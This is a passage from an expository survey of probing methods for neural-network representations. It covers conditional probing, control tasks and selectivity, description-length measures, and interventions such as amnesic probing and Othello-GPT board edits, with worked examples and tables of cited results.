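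Xu and colleagues define usable information by the best predictor in the family, regardless of how many examples it takes to find that predictor. The untrained LSTM's 93.8% is therefore a better guide to this than its 74.5%, even though the large drop between them is the clearest sign that its vectors are hard to learn from.

### What the activations add to a simpler representation

Researchers often train one probe on a network's activations and another on a simple baseline, such as word embeddings, then subtract the baseline score from the activation score. Hewitt and colleagues show that this can undervalue a network that has discarded information that the baseline contains.

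Suppose that 900 of 1,000 words have only one possible part of speech, and the other 100 are equally likely to be nouns or verbs. A probe on word embeddings gets the 900 right and half of the rest, for a score of 95%. If a network's vectors distinguish nouns from verbs in the ambiguous cases but no longer identify the words, a probe on them gets those 100 right but only half of the 900, for a score of 55%. Subtracting the embedding score from the network score gives −40 points, even though a probe with access to both the embeddings and the network's vectors could get every word right.

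Conditional probing measures this last quantity. If B is the baseline representation and h the activations, it trains one probe on the two lists of numbers joined together and another on B with zeros in place of h:

gain = score of [B; h] − score of [B; 0].

With the logarithmic penalty as the score, the gain estimates the conditional usable information

I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h).

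Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to ELMo, a language model with two LSTM layers above its word embeddings. Subtracting the embeddings' score from each layer's score gave gains of 0.20 and 0.16 bits on part of speech. The conditional gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so half of the second layer's apparent deficit relative to the first came from losing information that the embeddings already supplied. In the transformer RoBERTa, part-of-speech information seemed to decay in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available in the embeddings was decaying, while the information the network had added from context lasted into much deeper layers. For named entities and sentiment, both methods showed the same trend.

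Activations can give a positive gain even when the baseline already contains the same information. If B consists of a and b, and h records whether exactly one of them is high, adding h gives a linear probe a gain of one full bit, although a and b already determine the answer. This gain is useful for testing whether the network has done some computation. To test whether it has done more than make a cue readable, we need to include the cue in the baseline in a readable form or use a baseline probe powerful enough to find it.

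### When the gain halves because the data changed

The gain also depends on how much there is to add. Garg demonstrates this with the small transformers that combine the results of several studies, as in a medical meta-analysis. Each study i reports an estimate xᵢ of some effect and the variance σᵢ² due to its limited sample. The true effect also varies from study to study, with a variance τ² that the network never receives. A good average gives study i the weight

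wᵢ = 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²),

and the probe predicts log(w₁ + … + w_K), the logarithm of the total weight. The baseline B contains only summaries of the sampling variances σᵢ². To do much better, the network has to infer τ² from how widely the estimates scatter.

Garg used linear probes to test the network, first on data like its training data and then on much noisier studies. The figures are R² values averaged over five training runs.

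| | Original data | Noisier data |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling variances alone (floor) | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Sampling variances and activations | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Conditional gain | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Headroom | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The gain and the headroom, which is the most that a linear probe could gain from features of the full input, both fell by about half. The gain is therefore nearly the same share of the headroom both times (rounding and averaging account for the small difference from 0.95). Judged by the gain alone, the network's representation would seem to have become about half as informative.

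The headroom fell mainly because noisier studies provide less information about τ². Differences between the estimates of large, precise studies mostly reflect real differences in the effect. Small studies' estimates scatter widely even when the effect doesn't vary, so a given amount of scatter is compatible with many values of τ². If the total variance doubles, each study provides only a quarter as much information about τ². The total weight also depends less on τ² when sampling variance is large, which makes the weight easier to predict from the baseline. Garg's exact floors and ceilings imply that about four-fifths of the lost headroom came from the falling ceiling and the rest from the rising floor.

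The 0.95 is relative to a modest ceiling of 0.63, which a linear probe reaches on summary features of the original input. With nonlinear probes and the exact ceilings, the shares are lower but also show no decline.

Although the share stayed stable, the network performed worse on the noisier data. Its squared error in estimating the overall effect was 3% above that of a reference method with access to the true τ² on the original data, and about twice the reference error on the noisier data. Some of that increase is unavoidable because τ² is harder to infer from noisy studies, but the probe can't show how much comes from the network using the information in its activations poorly.

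## Control tasks, selectivity and description length

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks, which change the labels instead of replacing the network with an untrained one. The experimenter trains the same probe again on meaningless labels, and the probe's score on them shows how much it can learn by memorising.

### A random label for every word

To build a control task for parts of speech, the experimenter draws one tag at random for each distinct word in the vocabulary, with roughly the frequencies of the real tags. She relabels the whole corpus, giving a word its random tag wherever it occurs. Then she trains a new probe of the same design on these labels and subtracts:

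selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

For example, suppose a language has only the words "people", "can" and "fish", and she draws "verb", "verb" and "noun" for them.

| Sentence | Real tags | Control tags |
|---|---|---|
| People can fish | noun, auxiliary, verb | verb, verb, noun |
| Fish can fish | noun, auxiliary, verb | noun, verb, noun |

If the network's vectors encode only which word is present, a probe can learn all the control tags and score 100%. On the real task, the best it can do is label "fish" a verb every time, which gets one word in six wrong and gives a score of 83%. Its selectivity is therefore 83 − 100 = −17 points.

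If the vectors contain only the part of speech, the probe scores 100% on the real task. On the control task it can learn to answer "verb" for auxiliaries and "noun" for verbs, but it can't separate "people" from the noun "fish", so it scores 83%, which gives it a selectivity of 17 points.

If the vectors contain both word identity and part of speech, the probe can score 100% on the part-of-speech task and the control task. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is then zero, although the network does represent parts of speech.

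In a real vocabulary of thousands of words, knowing that a word is a noun gives a probe almost no information about the word's random tag. To score high on the control task, the probe must identify individual words and memorize a tag for each. Its highest expected score is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

### Parts of speech and sentence structure

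Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo on a task with 45 tags. Their multilayer probes had 1,000 units in each hidden layer by default. The table gives each probe's accuracy on the real and control tasks and its selectivity, in percentage points.

| Probe | Default | With dropout | Narrowed to 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 | 97.1 − 67.3 = 29.8 | 97.0 − 64.0 = 33.0 |
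| One hidden layer | 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 | 97.5 − 93.4 = 4.1 | 97.2 − 80.6 = 16.6 |

The multilayer probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on random ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that its small advantage on real tags may come from its greater ability to memorise.

Dropout, which randomly sets some of a probe's values to zero during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it made the multilayer probe slightly less selective. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten worked much better and lowered the score on the real task by only 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights could also help.

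How well a probe learns random tags depends on more than its number of weights. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 numbers, so the ten-unit probe has about 10,700 weights and the default linear probe about 46,000. The ten-unit probe still learned more of the random tags, presumably because it isn't restricted to weighted sums.

Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised word labels, not that it did. In Zhang and Bowman's experiments, giving every word its most frequent tag was right only about 90% of the time, so a probe that scores 97.3% is probably also using context.

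Hewitt and Liang also probed for dependency edges, which link each word to the word it grammatically depends on, as "people" depends on "fish" in "People can fish". For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three rules, under which it always points to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The bilinear probe in the next table scores a pair of words by multiplying the two words' vectors with a single matrix of weights.

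| Probe | Default | With dropout | Chosen for selectivity and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0 − 82.4 = 6.6 | 90.4 − 73.7 = 16.7 | 91.0 − 83.1 = 7.9 |
| One hidden layer | 92.3 − 93.0 = −0.7 | 93.8 − 93.1 = 0.7 | 90.5 − 84.3 = 6.2 |

The paper's text attributes the 16.7 to the default bilinear probe, but its table gives 6.6 for that setting. Dropout therefore helped the bilinear probe considerably and the multilayer probe very little. Multilayer probes remained the most accurate on this task even after Hewitt and Liang tuned them for selectivity, so a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some of what ELMo contains about sentence structure.

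### Which layer knows more?

Earlier studies had found that probes predict parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang got the same result, but they also found that probes on the second layer were more selective. They also tested an untrained network that takes ELMo's trained word embeddings as input.

| Vectors | Linear probe: accuracy | Selectivity | One hidden layer: accuracy | Selectivity |
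|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 20.6 | 97.1% | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 | 97.3% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 | 97.0% | 8.8 |

Probes on the second layer are about as accurate as probes on an untrained network, which has learned nothing about context. But the linear probe's control score is 75.7% on the untrained network and 65.2% on the second layer, so individual words are much harder to identify from the second layer. Hewitt and Liang propose that probes on the first layer rely on word identity, which would explain that layer's small lead in accuracy.

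They describe the reversal as consistent across all their probes and both tasks, but in their own results the bilinear probe for dependency edges is an exception. Its selectivity was 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

The reversal proves that a 0.6-point difference in accuracy is too small to rank the layers. But the second layer doesn't necessarily represent parts of speech better, because a layer can become more selective just by losing information about which word it is processing, as the "people can fish" example shows.

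### A selective probe that tracks nothing

According to Barez and colleagues, high selectivity indicates that a probe succeeds because the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This would follow if memorisation were the only other explanation for the probe's success, but in tests of world models, easy cases are often a more serious alternative.

Suppose 1,000 test stories each describe a named person's beaker of red, green, blue or yellow liquid. In 800 of them, the liquid is the same colour at the end as at the start. One network's activations preserve only the opening colour. Another network follows the changes but makes mistakes. For the control task, a researcher assigns each owner's name a random colour, which is the answer in every story about that person. On both networks, the probe memorises a few names and scores 30% on this task, slightly above the 25% expected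 from guessing.

| Network | Unchanged (800) | Changed (200) | All | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserves the opening colour | 800 correct | 0 correct | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Follows the changes | 640 correct | 160 correct | 80% | 30% | 50 points |

The selectivity is the same, even though the probe on the first network never gets a changed beaker right. Repeating the opening colour doesn't help on the control task, because the random colours are unrelated to the opening. Subtracting the control accuracy therefore leaves the whole benefit of the shortcut in the selectivity score.

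Control tasks are better at detecting accuracy that comes from frequent answers. If the control labels have the same proportions of "yes" and "no" as the real ones, always answering "no" to the 100 yes-or-no questions about one box scores about equally well on both, so selectivity is close to zero. A probe that relies on each object's usual location gains no selectivity either, because it can perfectly learn a control task that assigns each object a fixed random box.

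A control task does not rule out the no-change rule, because the rule depends on the story and not on the name. Almost all of the Alchemy probes' answers were "as before" or "empty", so the probes could easily have passed this kind of test. Garg lists selectivity among the remedies that control a probe's capacity, but a probe needs very little capacity to copy an opening description that the activations already contain.

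### Controls that keep the suspected shortcut

A researcher who suspects a particular shortcut can build a control task on which that shortcut still works. In the beaker stories, she could shuffle the final colours only among stories whose beakers started with the same colour. The same number of beakers that started red would end red, but the labels would no longer depend on the instructions. A probe that reads only the opening colour would score 80% on these labels too, so its selectivity would fall from 50 points to zero.

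If the second network's activations also preserve the opening colour, its control score would also be 80%. A better probe on that network that got 95% of the real labels right would have a selectivity of 15 points out of a possible 20. But the probe in the table, which is right 80% of the time on both changed and unchanged beakers, would have a selectivity of zero. A matched control can therefore miss real tracking, so the researcher still has to score the changed beakers separately.

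Many published controls shuffle the labels completely. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for probes that sort the evidence available to a question-answering model into three classes. Average accuracy on 13 models was between 0.69 and 0.91 with the real labels and fell to 0.332, which is chance, with the shuffled ones. The drop rules out a fault in the procedure that would let the probe score well on any labels. It doesn't show whether the probe uses shortcuts, because complete shuffling also removes the link between shortcuts and labels. Nor does this control measure memorisation. Hewitt and Liang assign random labels to words, which recur in the test set, so a probe can reuse the labels it has memorised. When every example gets its own random label, memorised labels don't help the probe on new examples.

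*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) fills part of this gap by using a shuffled-label control and a classifier given only three- to five-letter sequences from the text. A probe has to outperform both before its score suggests that it detects anything beyond the text's wording.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) studied networks that track a changing state. Its control task gave each input sequence the complete series of correct states from another sequence. This preserves how often each state occurs at each position, so a probe can still learn those frequencies. For the order of three reshuffled items, which has six possible values, position alone gives 17.7% accuracy. The control probes scored 17–18% and the real ones at least 93.8%, so position explains almost none of the result. Repeating the opening order would also be right only about one time in six if the reshuffles were random,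 so the high score is stronger evidence here than it would be for beakers.

**Shuffled cities.** For coordinates, an error in kilometres takes the place of accuracy. Liétard and colleagues calculated their error reductions from the following formula, averaging the control error over ten shuffles of the coordinates:

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task).

A linear probe on the larger BERT model was off by 3,077 km on average with the real coordinates and by 6,911 km with the shuffled ones. The error reduction is 1 − 3,077/6,911, or 0.55. A linear probe that predicted country populations from Word2Vec had a negative error reduction (−0.24), which means that it did worse than its control.

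The control error used as the denominator depends on the probe. With shuffled coordinates, linear probes on city names were off by about 6,900–7,100 km and multilayer probes by about 7,800–8,100 km, probably because the multilayer probes fitted more of the noise in their training labels. This larger control error makes multilayer probes look better. For Word2Vec, the multilayer probe's error of 2,612 km is 67% below its own control error but 62% below the linear probe's.

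Shuffling coordinates among all the cities also doesn't show whether the network encodes anything more specific than a city's country. A stricter control would shuffle coordinates only among cities in the same country. A probe that could extract only the country would do equally well on the real and shuffled coordinates, so any advantage on the real ones would have to come from information about where cities lie within their countries.

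**Positions in a chain of thought.** In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had a language model write out its reasoning on a question and recorded the hidden-state vector at each token. They then copied these vectors one at a time into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled a vector "recovering" if the answer was right and "failed" otherwise. Linear probes predicted these labels from the vectors on held-out questions, with an average AUROC over 25 tasks of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

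Earlier work had found that vectors from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often. A probe could therefore do fairly well by inferring a vector's position and predicting the usual success rate at that position. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two sets of control probes to measure this.

| Control | How it assigns labels | Control AUROC (Llama / Qwen) | Selectivity (Llama / Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
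| Origin | One random label for each position | 0.615 / 0.599 | 0.221 / 0.197 |
| Within-position | Real labels, shuffled among vectors at the same position | 0.552 / 0.532 | 0.284 / 0.263 |

The origin control follows Hewitt and Liang's design, with positions in place of words, and measures how well a probe can memorise positions. The within-position control measures how much accuracy a probe can gain from the actual success rates, which is little above the chance level of 0.5. Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 probes (25 tasks on two models). The smallest value was 0.042, on a task where the probe itself was barely above chance.

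This is good evidence that the probes detect something other than position, but it doesn't identify what. Shuffling labels within a position moves them between questions, so a probe that detected easy questions, on which more of the copied vectors succeed, would also have positive selectivity. Shuffling the labels within each question would test that explanation.

### When there is no word to memorise

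Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to extend them to properties of sentences. Most claims about world models concern whole situations. A beaker's final contents don't belong to any one word, so the invented example needed named owners to give the probe something to memorise.

Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, tested probes on three tasks in six languages. They built a control task only for parts of speech, and selectivity was positive at every layer for every language except Igbo. News topics belong to whole articles and names can span several words, so for those two tasks they compared the probes with untrained networks instead.

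Testing only on words absent from the probe's training data is another way to prevent memorisation. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) does this for probes that count the letters in words, and argues that control tasks then have no purpose. But *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) warns that the unseen words in an ordinary test set are mostly rare, so accuracy on them may not represent the language. Testing on new words also leaves other cues in place. In the Llama-2 map experiments, for example, the names were new to the probes, but their spelling still predicted much of the location.

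### What else changes the control score

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case in which control tasks and untrained networks lead to opposite conclusions. Their "prompting" probe puts trainable vectors in front of the sentence, and the frozen language model GPT-2 then predicts a symbol that stands for the part of speech, without an added classifier. They compared it with two ordinary probes, on trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

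| Probe | Trained: real task | Trained: control | Selectivity | Random: real task | Random: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| Multilayer | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Linear | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 | 38.84% | 35.76% |

Judged by selectivity, the prompting probe appears to memorise the most of the three. On the random network, though, its accuracy is barely above the 12.58% from always guessing the most frequent tag, so it seems to learn almost nothing by itself.

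All three probes did much worse on random tags when the network's weights were random too, so the trained network must have helped them. The paper attributes the problem to the assumption that the control score measures only the probe, since random tags can't be in the network. It tentatively suggests that the prompting probe benefits most from the trained network because its trainable vectors act inside the network and redirect what it has already learned, whereas a random network supplies only noise.

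The objection is correct, and Hewitt and Liang's results support it, since the same probe design got different control scores on different layers. They compare probes to craftspeople, whose work depends on their materials as well as their skill. But the prompting probe could still have memorised part of the real task, because on the trained network it learned three-quarters of an arbitrary list of tags. Its failure on the random network can't rule that out, because it failed at everything there.

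Selectivity scores from different papers are also hard to compare because they depend on choices that papers don't always report. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, got 96% on parts of speech and 63% on the control task with a multilayer probe, for a selectivity of 33 points. They considered this in line with accepted probes, and it is far above the 4.5 points of Hewitt and Liang's default multilayer probe. But they used 17 tags instead of 45, a different network and different texts, and they stopped training the control probe after as many steps as the real one had needed. Random tags usually take longer to learn, so stopping early can lower the control score. Hewitt and Liang found that early stopping made little difference for parts of speech, so the other choices may matter more. Unseen words could also matter. If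 10% of the test words are new to the probe, it can score only a little over 90% on the control task, even with perfect memorisation.

Pimentel and colleagues reject the question behind control tasks. Hewitt and Liang ask whether a representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has just learned the task, which Pimentel and colleagues call a false dichotomy, because a probe can only estimate the information in the vectors by learning the task. In place of random labels they use a "control function" c, which discards part of the representation R. For example, c can replace each vector with a fixed vector for the word, which removes the context. The gain is the information that this step loses about the label T:

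gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)).

For dependency labels, the estimated gain from BERT's contextual representations was at most 12%. A control function c suits a study of world models better than random labels do, because the researcher chooses what information c retains. If c retained only a beaker's initial colour, a probe that relied on that colour would show no gain.

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two approaches agree more than this dispute suggests. If researchers compute both selectivity and gain from the probabilities that probes assign to the correct labels, the two measures estimate information with very similar errors. But selectivity is usually measured as a difference in accuracy, and in that form its rank correlation with gain across many probes was only 0.09–0.16 in three languages.

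### Counting bits instead of errors

Zhang and Bowman separated trained from untrained networks by giving the probe less training data, and Hewitt and Liang separated real from random labels by making the probe smaller. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines both ideas in a single measure, the number of bits Alice needs to send Bob all the labels when both already have the network's vectors. Alice can use fewer bits by encoding the labels with a probe's predictions, because a label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to get it to him.

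In the *online code*, Alice never sends the probe. She sends the labels in blocks, and after each block both of them train the same probe on everything sent so far. They then use it to encode the next block. Let t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S be the numbers of labels sent after each block, with t_S = n, and let K be the number of possible labels. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their vectors),

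where the sum runs over i from 1 to S − 1 and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. The first block costs log₂ K bits per label because there is no probe yet.

In an invented example, Alice sends 1,000 labels, each taking one of four possible values. For simplicity, the probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

| Labels sent | Real task: probability | Bits | Control task: probability | Bits |
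|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 0.25 | 200 | 0.25 | 200 |
| Next 300 | 0.80 | 97 | 0.30 | 521 |
| Last 600 | 0.95 | 44 | 0.60 | 442 |
| All 1,000 | | 341 | | 1,163 |

Without a probe, encoding the labels would take 2,000 bits. A probe trained on all 1,000 labels might be equally accurate on both tasks, but the control task would still have the longer code because the probe needed more examples to learn it.

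In the *variational code*, Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly, and training balances the number of bits needed to send them against the accuracy of the predictions. Training removes units that don't improve the predictions enough to justify the extra bits, so the size of the final probe is also informative.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table lists the real task before the control task, and "kbits" are thousands of bits.

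| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Online code (kbits) | Variational code (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| First | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| Second | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

On the word embeddings, the probe predicts random tags better than real ones, so its selectivity is negative. This makes sense because a word's embedding always determines its random tag but not its part of speech in a particular sentence. Yet the random tags take almost twice as many bits to encode. They also require a much larger variational probe, which keeps 214 and 137 of the 1,000 units in its two hidden layers, compared with 33 and 49 for the real tags.

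The result stayed the same when Voita and Titov varied the probe. In eight of ten settings, accuracy on the word embeddings was higher for random tags than for real ones, but the real tags always had the shorter code. The online code for the real task varied only between 163 and 173 kbits, while the control task's code ranged from 275 to 438 kbits and was longest for the smallest probes. The difference between the two lengths therefore still depends on the size of the probe, though its sign is the same in all ten settings.

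Description length also separates trained from random networks more clearly than accuracy does. In another experiment, Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's layers above the embeddings with random ones. Part-of-speech accuracy for the first layer fell from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the online code grew from 192 to 294 kbits. The random layer's code was still much shorter than the 462 kbits for the embeddings alone.

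The two methods disagree about which ELMo layer is better. The first layer has the shorter code for real tags (96 kbits against 115), while Hewitt and Liang's selectivity favours the second. Description length measures how easily a probe learns the real tags, whatever information it uses. Selectivity lowers a layer's score if its vectors also make individual words easy to identify.

Both methods reward a shortcut that is easy to learn. In the beaker stories, a few examples would be enough for a probe to discover that the final colour is usually the opening one. Suppose it then gives the opening colour a probability of 0.8 and splits the rest evenly among the other three. An unchanged beaker costs 0.32 bits and a changed one 3.9 bits, so the 1,000 labels cost

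800 × 0.32 + 200 × 3.9 ≈ 1,040 bits,

about half of the 2,000 bits they would cost without a probe. The total looks like a success, although the activations contain nothing about the changes. The cost per case gives the shortcut away, because each changed beaker costs almost twice as much as the 2 bits of a blind guess. A researcher can therefore report the code length for changed cases separately, or count only the savings beyond those 1,040 bits, in the same spirit as conditional probing.

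## Whether the network uses what the probe reads

A probe that beats a text-only classifier, an untrained network and a control task has found a property that training made easy to extract, but the network may not use that property.

### Properties that the network doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the task, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish between the answers. Probes could still read the tense of new sentences from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network of the same design trained on the same number of ordinary examples and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word embeddings that the networks started with.

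This shows that a network can carry a property along without its task ever rewarding it. To find out whether the output depends on the property, a researcher has to change the activations and look at the output, which is called an intervention. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT by deleting properties from its last layer:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
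2. Remove the directions that the probe uses from every vector. For a single direction w of length 1, the new vector is h′ = h − (w · h)w, which makes w · h′ zero.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until probes do hardly better than always giving the most frequent label.
4. Pass the remaining vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer.

A probe was 85.1% accurate at detecting whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most frequent label. Deleting this information changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.0% to 94.2%, so the final step made no use of it. Both accuracies are high because BERT's input included the words it had to predict. Elazar and colleagues point out that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries.

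Deleting information about the type of grammatical link between words, such as subject or object, lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%. But this deletion removed 738 of the vector's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy to 12.3%. So about 82 of the 87 points would have been lost regardless of what information the removed directions held.

### Syntax probes and tests of syntax

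If models rely on the sentence structure that probes extract, the models with the best probe scores might also make the best grammatical judgements. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, looked for this relationship in 32 language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of linear probe to recover which words depend on which. They tested the models' judgements with BLiMP, which contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In one pair, the correct sentence is "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" and the incorrect one ends in "donates". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

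None of the three probes significantly predicted the models' overall accuracy (p = 0.117, 0.157 and 0.998), and the best accounted for only about 5% of its variation. Agarwal and colleagues also split BLiMP into 13 grammatical phenomena. Two of the probes predicted accuracy on one phenomenon, the agreement of words like "herself" with the person they refer to. But a control probe, trained only to recover similarities between word meanings, predicted accuracy on another, irregular forms. A correlation with a single phenomenon is therefore weak evidence that a model uses syntax.

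The results for single sentences were no better. In four difficult sets, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe found the most important link, such as the one between "guests" and "donate". On three of these sets, the probe and the model succeeded or failed together in only about 40–60% of cases for most models. For comparison, two unrelated tests that each succeed 60% of the time would match in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of cases. Only eight of all 67 sets had at least five models with significantly better probe scores on the pairs they judged correctly.

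These results show that a syntax probe's score is a poor guide to how well a model will handle grammar. They don't show that the models ignore syntax. The models' overall accuracies differed by only about ten percentage points, and those differences could have other causes if all the models used sentence structure equally well.

### Swapping the description of a beaker

Li and colleagues also intervened on BART and T5 in their 2021 Alchemy study, in four steps:

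1. Write two texts with the same opening. One ends by draining all the liquid from the first beaker and the other by draining all the liquid from the second.
2. Run both texts through the encoder.
3. Take the vectors for the first text, and replace those at the opening description of the second beaker with the corresponding vectors from the second text.
4. Let the decoder write the next instruction from this mixture.

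Neither text describes both beakers as empty. But if the vectors at each beaker's description record its current state, the mixture represents both as empty, and the next instruction should not try to pour, drain or mix the contents of either one. The texts and the models' fine-tuning data came from a computer-generated version of Alchemy, so that a program could check the instructions. The table gives the share of instructions that were possible with each beaker empty, for BART and then T5.

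| Vectors | First beaker empty | Second beaker empty | Both empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text | 96.2% / 93.0% | 21.6% / 40.8% | 20.4% / 37.9% |
| Second text | 24.1% / 37.9% | 87.7% / 87.2% | 16.1% / 29.1% |
| Mixture | 86.7% / 86.8% | 64.8% / 84.5% | 57.7% / 75.4% |

With the mixed vectors, 57.7% of BART's instructions and 75.4% of T5's were consistent with both beakers being empty, compared with at most 20.4% and 37.9% with the unmixed vectors. The mixed vectors clearly affect what the decoder writes. A text that actually drains both beakers would have given a useful ceiling for these percentages, since even the unmixed vectors sometimes led to impossible instructions.

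Kim and Schuster object that the swapped beaker had always been drained. The word "drain" might change the vectors at that beaker's description, and the swap would carry that change into the other text. The decoder could then avoid the beaker without any information about how much liquid it had held or what colour it was. They conclude that the experiment mainly shows the effect of one word and needs repeating with operations that don't reveal the final state.

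One way to do this would be to reorder the instructions. Suppose three beakers each start with one unit of red liquid.

| Instructions | Second beaker at the end |
|---|---|
| Pour the third beaker into the second. Pour the first beaker into the third. | 2 red |
| Pour the first beaker into the third. Pour the third beaker into the second. | 3 red |

Both texts contain the same words and open with the same description of the second beaker. A researcher could copy the vectors at that description from each text into a third text, in which nobody touches the second beaker, and compare the probabilities the decoder then assigns to the instruction "Drain 3 units from the second beaker". If the vectors record the amount of liquid, the instruction should be more probable with the vectors from the text that leaves three units in that beaker.

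The order of the instructions might affect the vectors for some other reason, so the experiment would need a baseline in which order makes no difference to the second beaker. If the first beaker's liquid goes into a fourth beaker instead of the third, the second beaker ends with two units in either order. Swapping in the vectors from either version of the text should then have about the same effect.

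BART and T5 might well fail this test, since Kim and Schuster found that the Alchemy probe was hardly ever right about beakers with new contents.

### Editing the Othello board

The board in Othello-GPT has passed a harder test. In the 2022 Othello study, Li and colleagues picked a position, changed one square on paper, and edited the activations until their multilayer probe read the altered board. Each step of the edit was

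x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where x is the vector at the latest move, L is the probe's error relative to the altered board and α sets the size of the step. They applied the edit in five successive layers and let the network predict the next move.

If N moves are legal on the altered board, the network's N most probable moves should be exactly those. The score is the number of illegal moves in the network's top N plus the number of legal moves missing from it. Nanda and colleagues used the same score with a much simpler edit. They added a multiple of the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the vector. The "no edit" column in the next table gives the score for the network's ordinary predictions, measured against the altered board.

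| Edit | Errors, no edit | Errors, with edit |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer probe, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Multilayer probe, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Linear probe, change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Linear probe, erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Linear probe, second half of the game | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Linear probe, undo a flip from the latest move | 1.69 | 0.49 |

Errors come in pairs, because every illegal move among the top N takes the place of a legal one. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at most 6% of positions had any error.

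This is much stronger evidence than the beaker swap. The new legal moves depend on how the changed disc lines up with others on the board, so the later layers have to combine the edited square with the rest of the position. A mark on one square, such as "this disc has changed", would not be enough to find those moves. The network also can't be recalling a similar game, because no legal game leads to the unreachable boards, and the edits worked at least as well there. The linear edit only adds one fixed direction per square, which can't compute which moves are legal, so it also addresses the concern that a powerful multilayer probe found some unnatural change that happened to produce the right moves.

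The edit was least successful, however, on discs that the latest move had flipped, which are the closest counterpart to the beakers with new contents. Nanda and colleagues removed 71% of the errors by subtracting the "flipped" direction from these squares, compared with 96% by changing the owner of a disc. Part of the difference may come from the choice of direction, because the network represents the disc's owner separately.

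Edits also have to cover enough layers. In one example from the 2022 study, the network restored the original disc in the layer after the first edit, and the change lasted only with repeated edits. The network can evidently still compute the true board from the list of moves, so its predictions don't depend only on the board in any single layer. Edits still worked in the second half of the game, when the network sometimes finds the legal moves before it represents the full board correctly. The board therefore contributes to the predictions there, though other information may too.

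### What to compare an intervention with

Like a probe's accuracy, an intervention's score is an average over test cases, so easy cases can inflate it. Changing the owner of an Othello disc sometimes leaves the legal moves unchanged. If this happened in 700 of 1,000 positions, an edit with no effect would get 70% of positions right, and an edit that worked in half of the other 300 would get 85%. The published Othello results don't separate these two groups, but their average errors are so close to zero that the edits must also have worked in most of the positions where the legal moves changed.

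An intervention therefore needs a baseline of its own and a separate score for its non-trivial cases, the ones in which the edit should change the output. The right baseline depends on the claim:

- If the claim is that deleting a property harms the network, the comparison should be with deleting equally many random directions, as in the BERT experiment.
- If the claim is that an edit produces a particular new output, making no edit is the minimum comparison. An edit of the same size in a random direction shows whether any disturbance would do.
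- If a single word might explain the effect, the comparison should be with vectors from a text that contains the same word but ends in a different state.

The cases in which the output should stay the same are still useful, because they show whether the edit damages anything else.

### A street map that does not fit together

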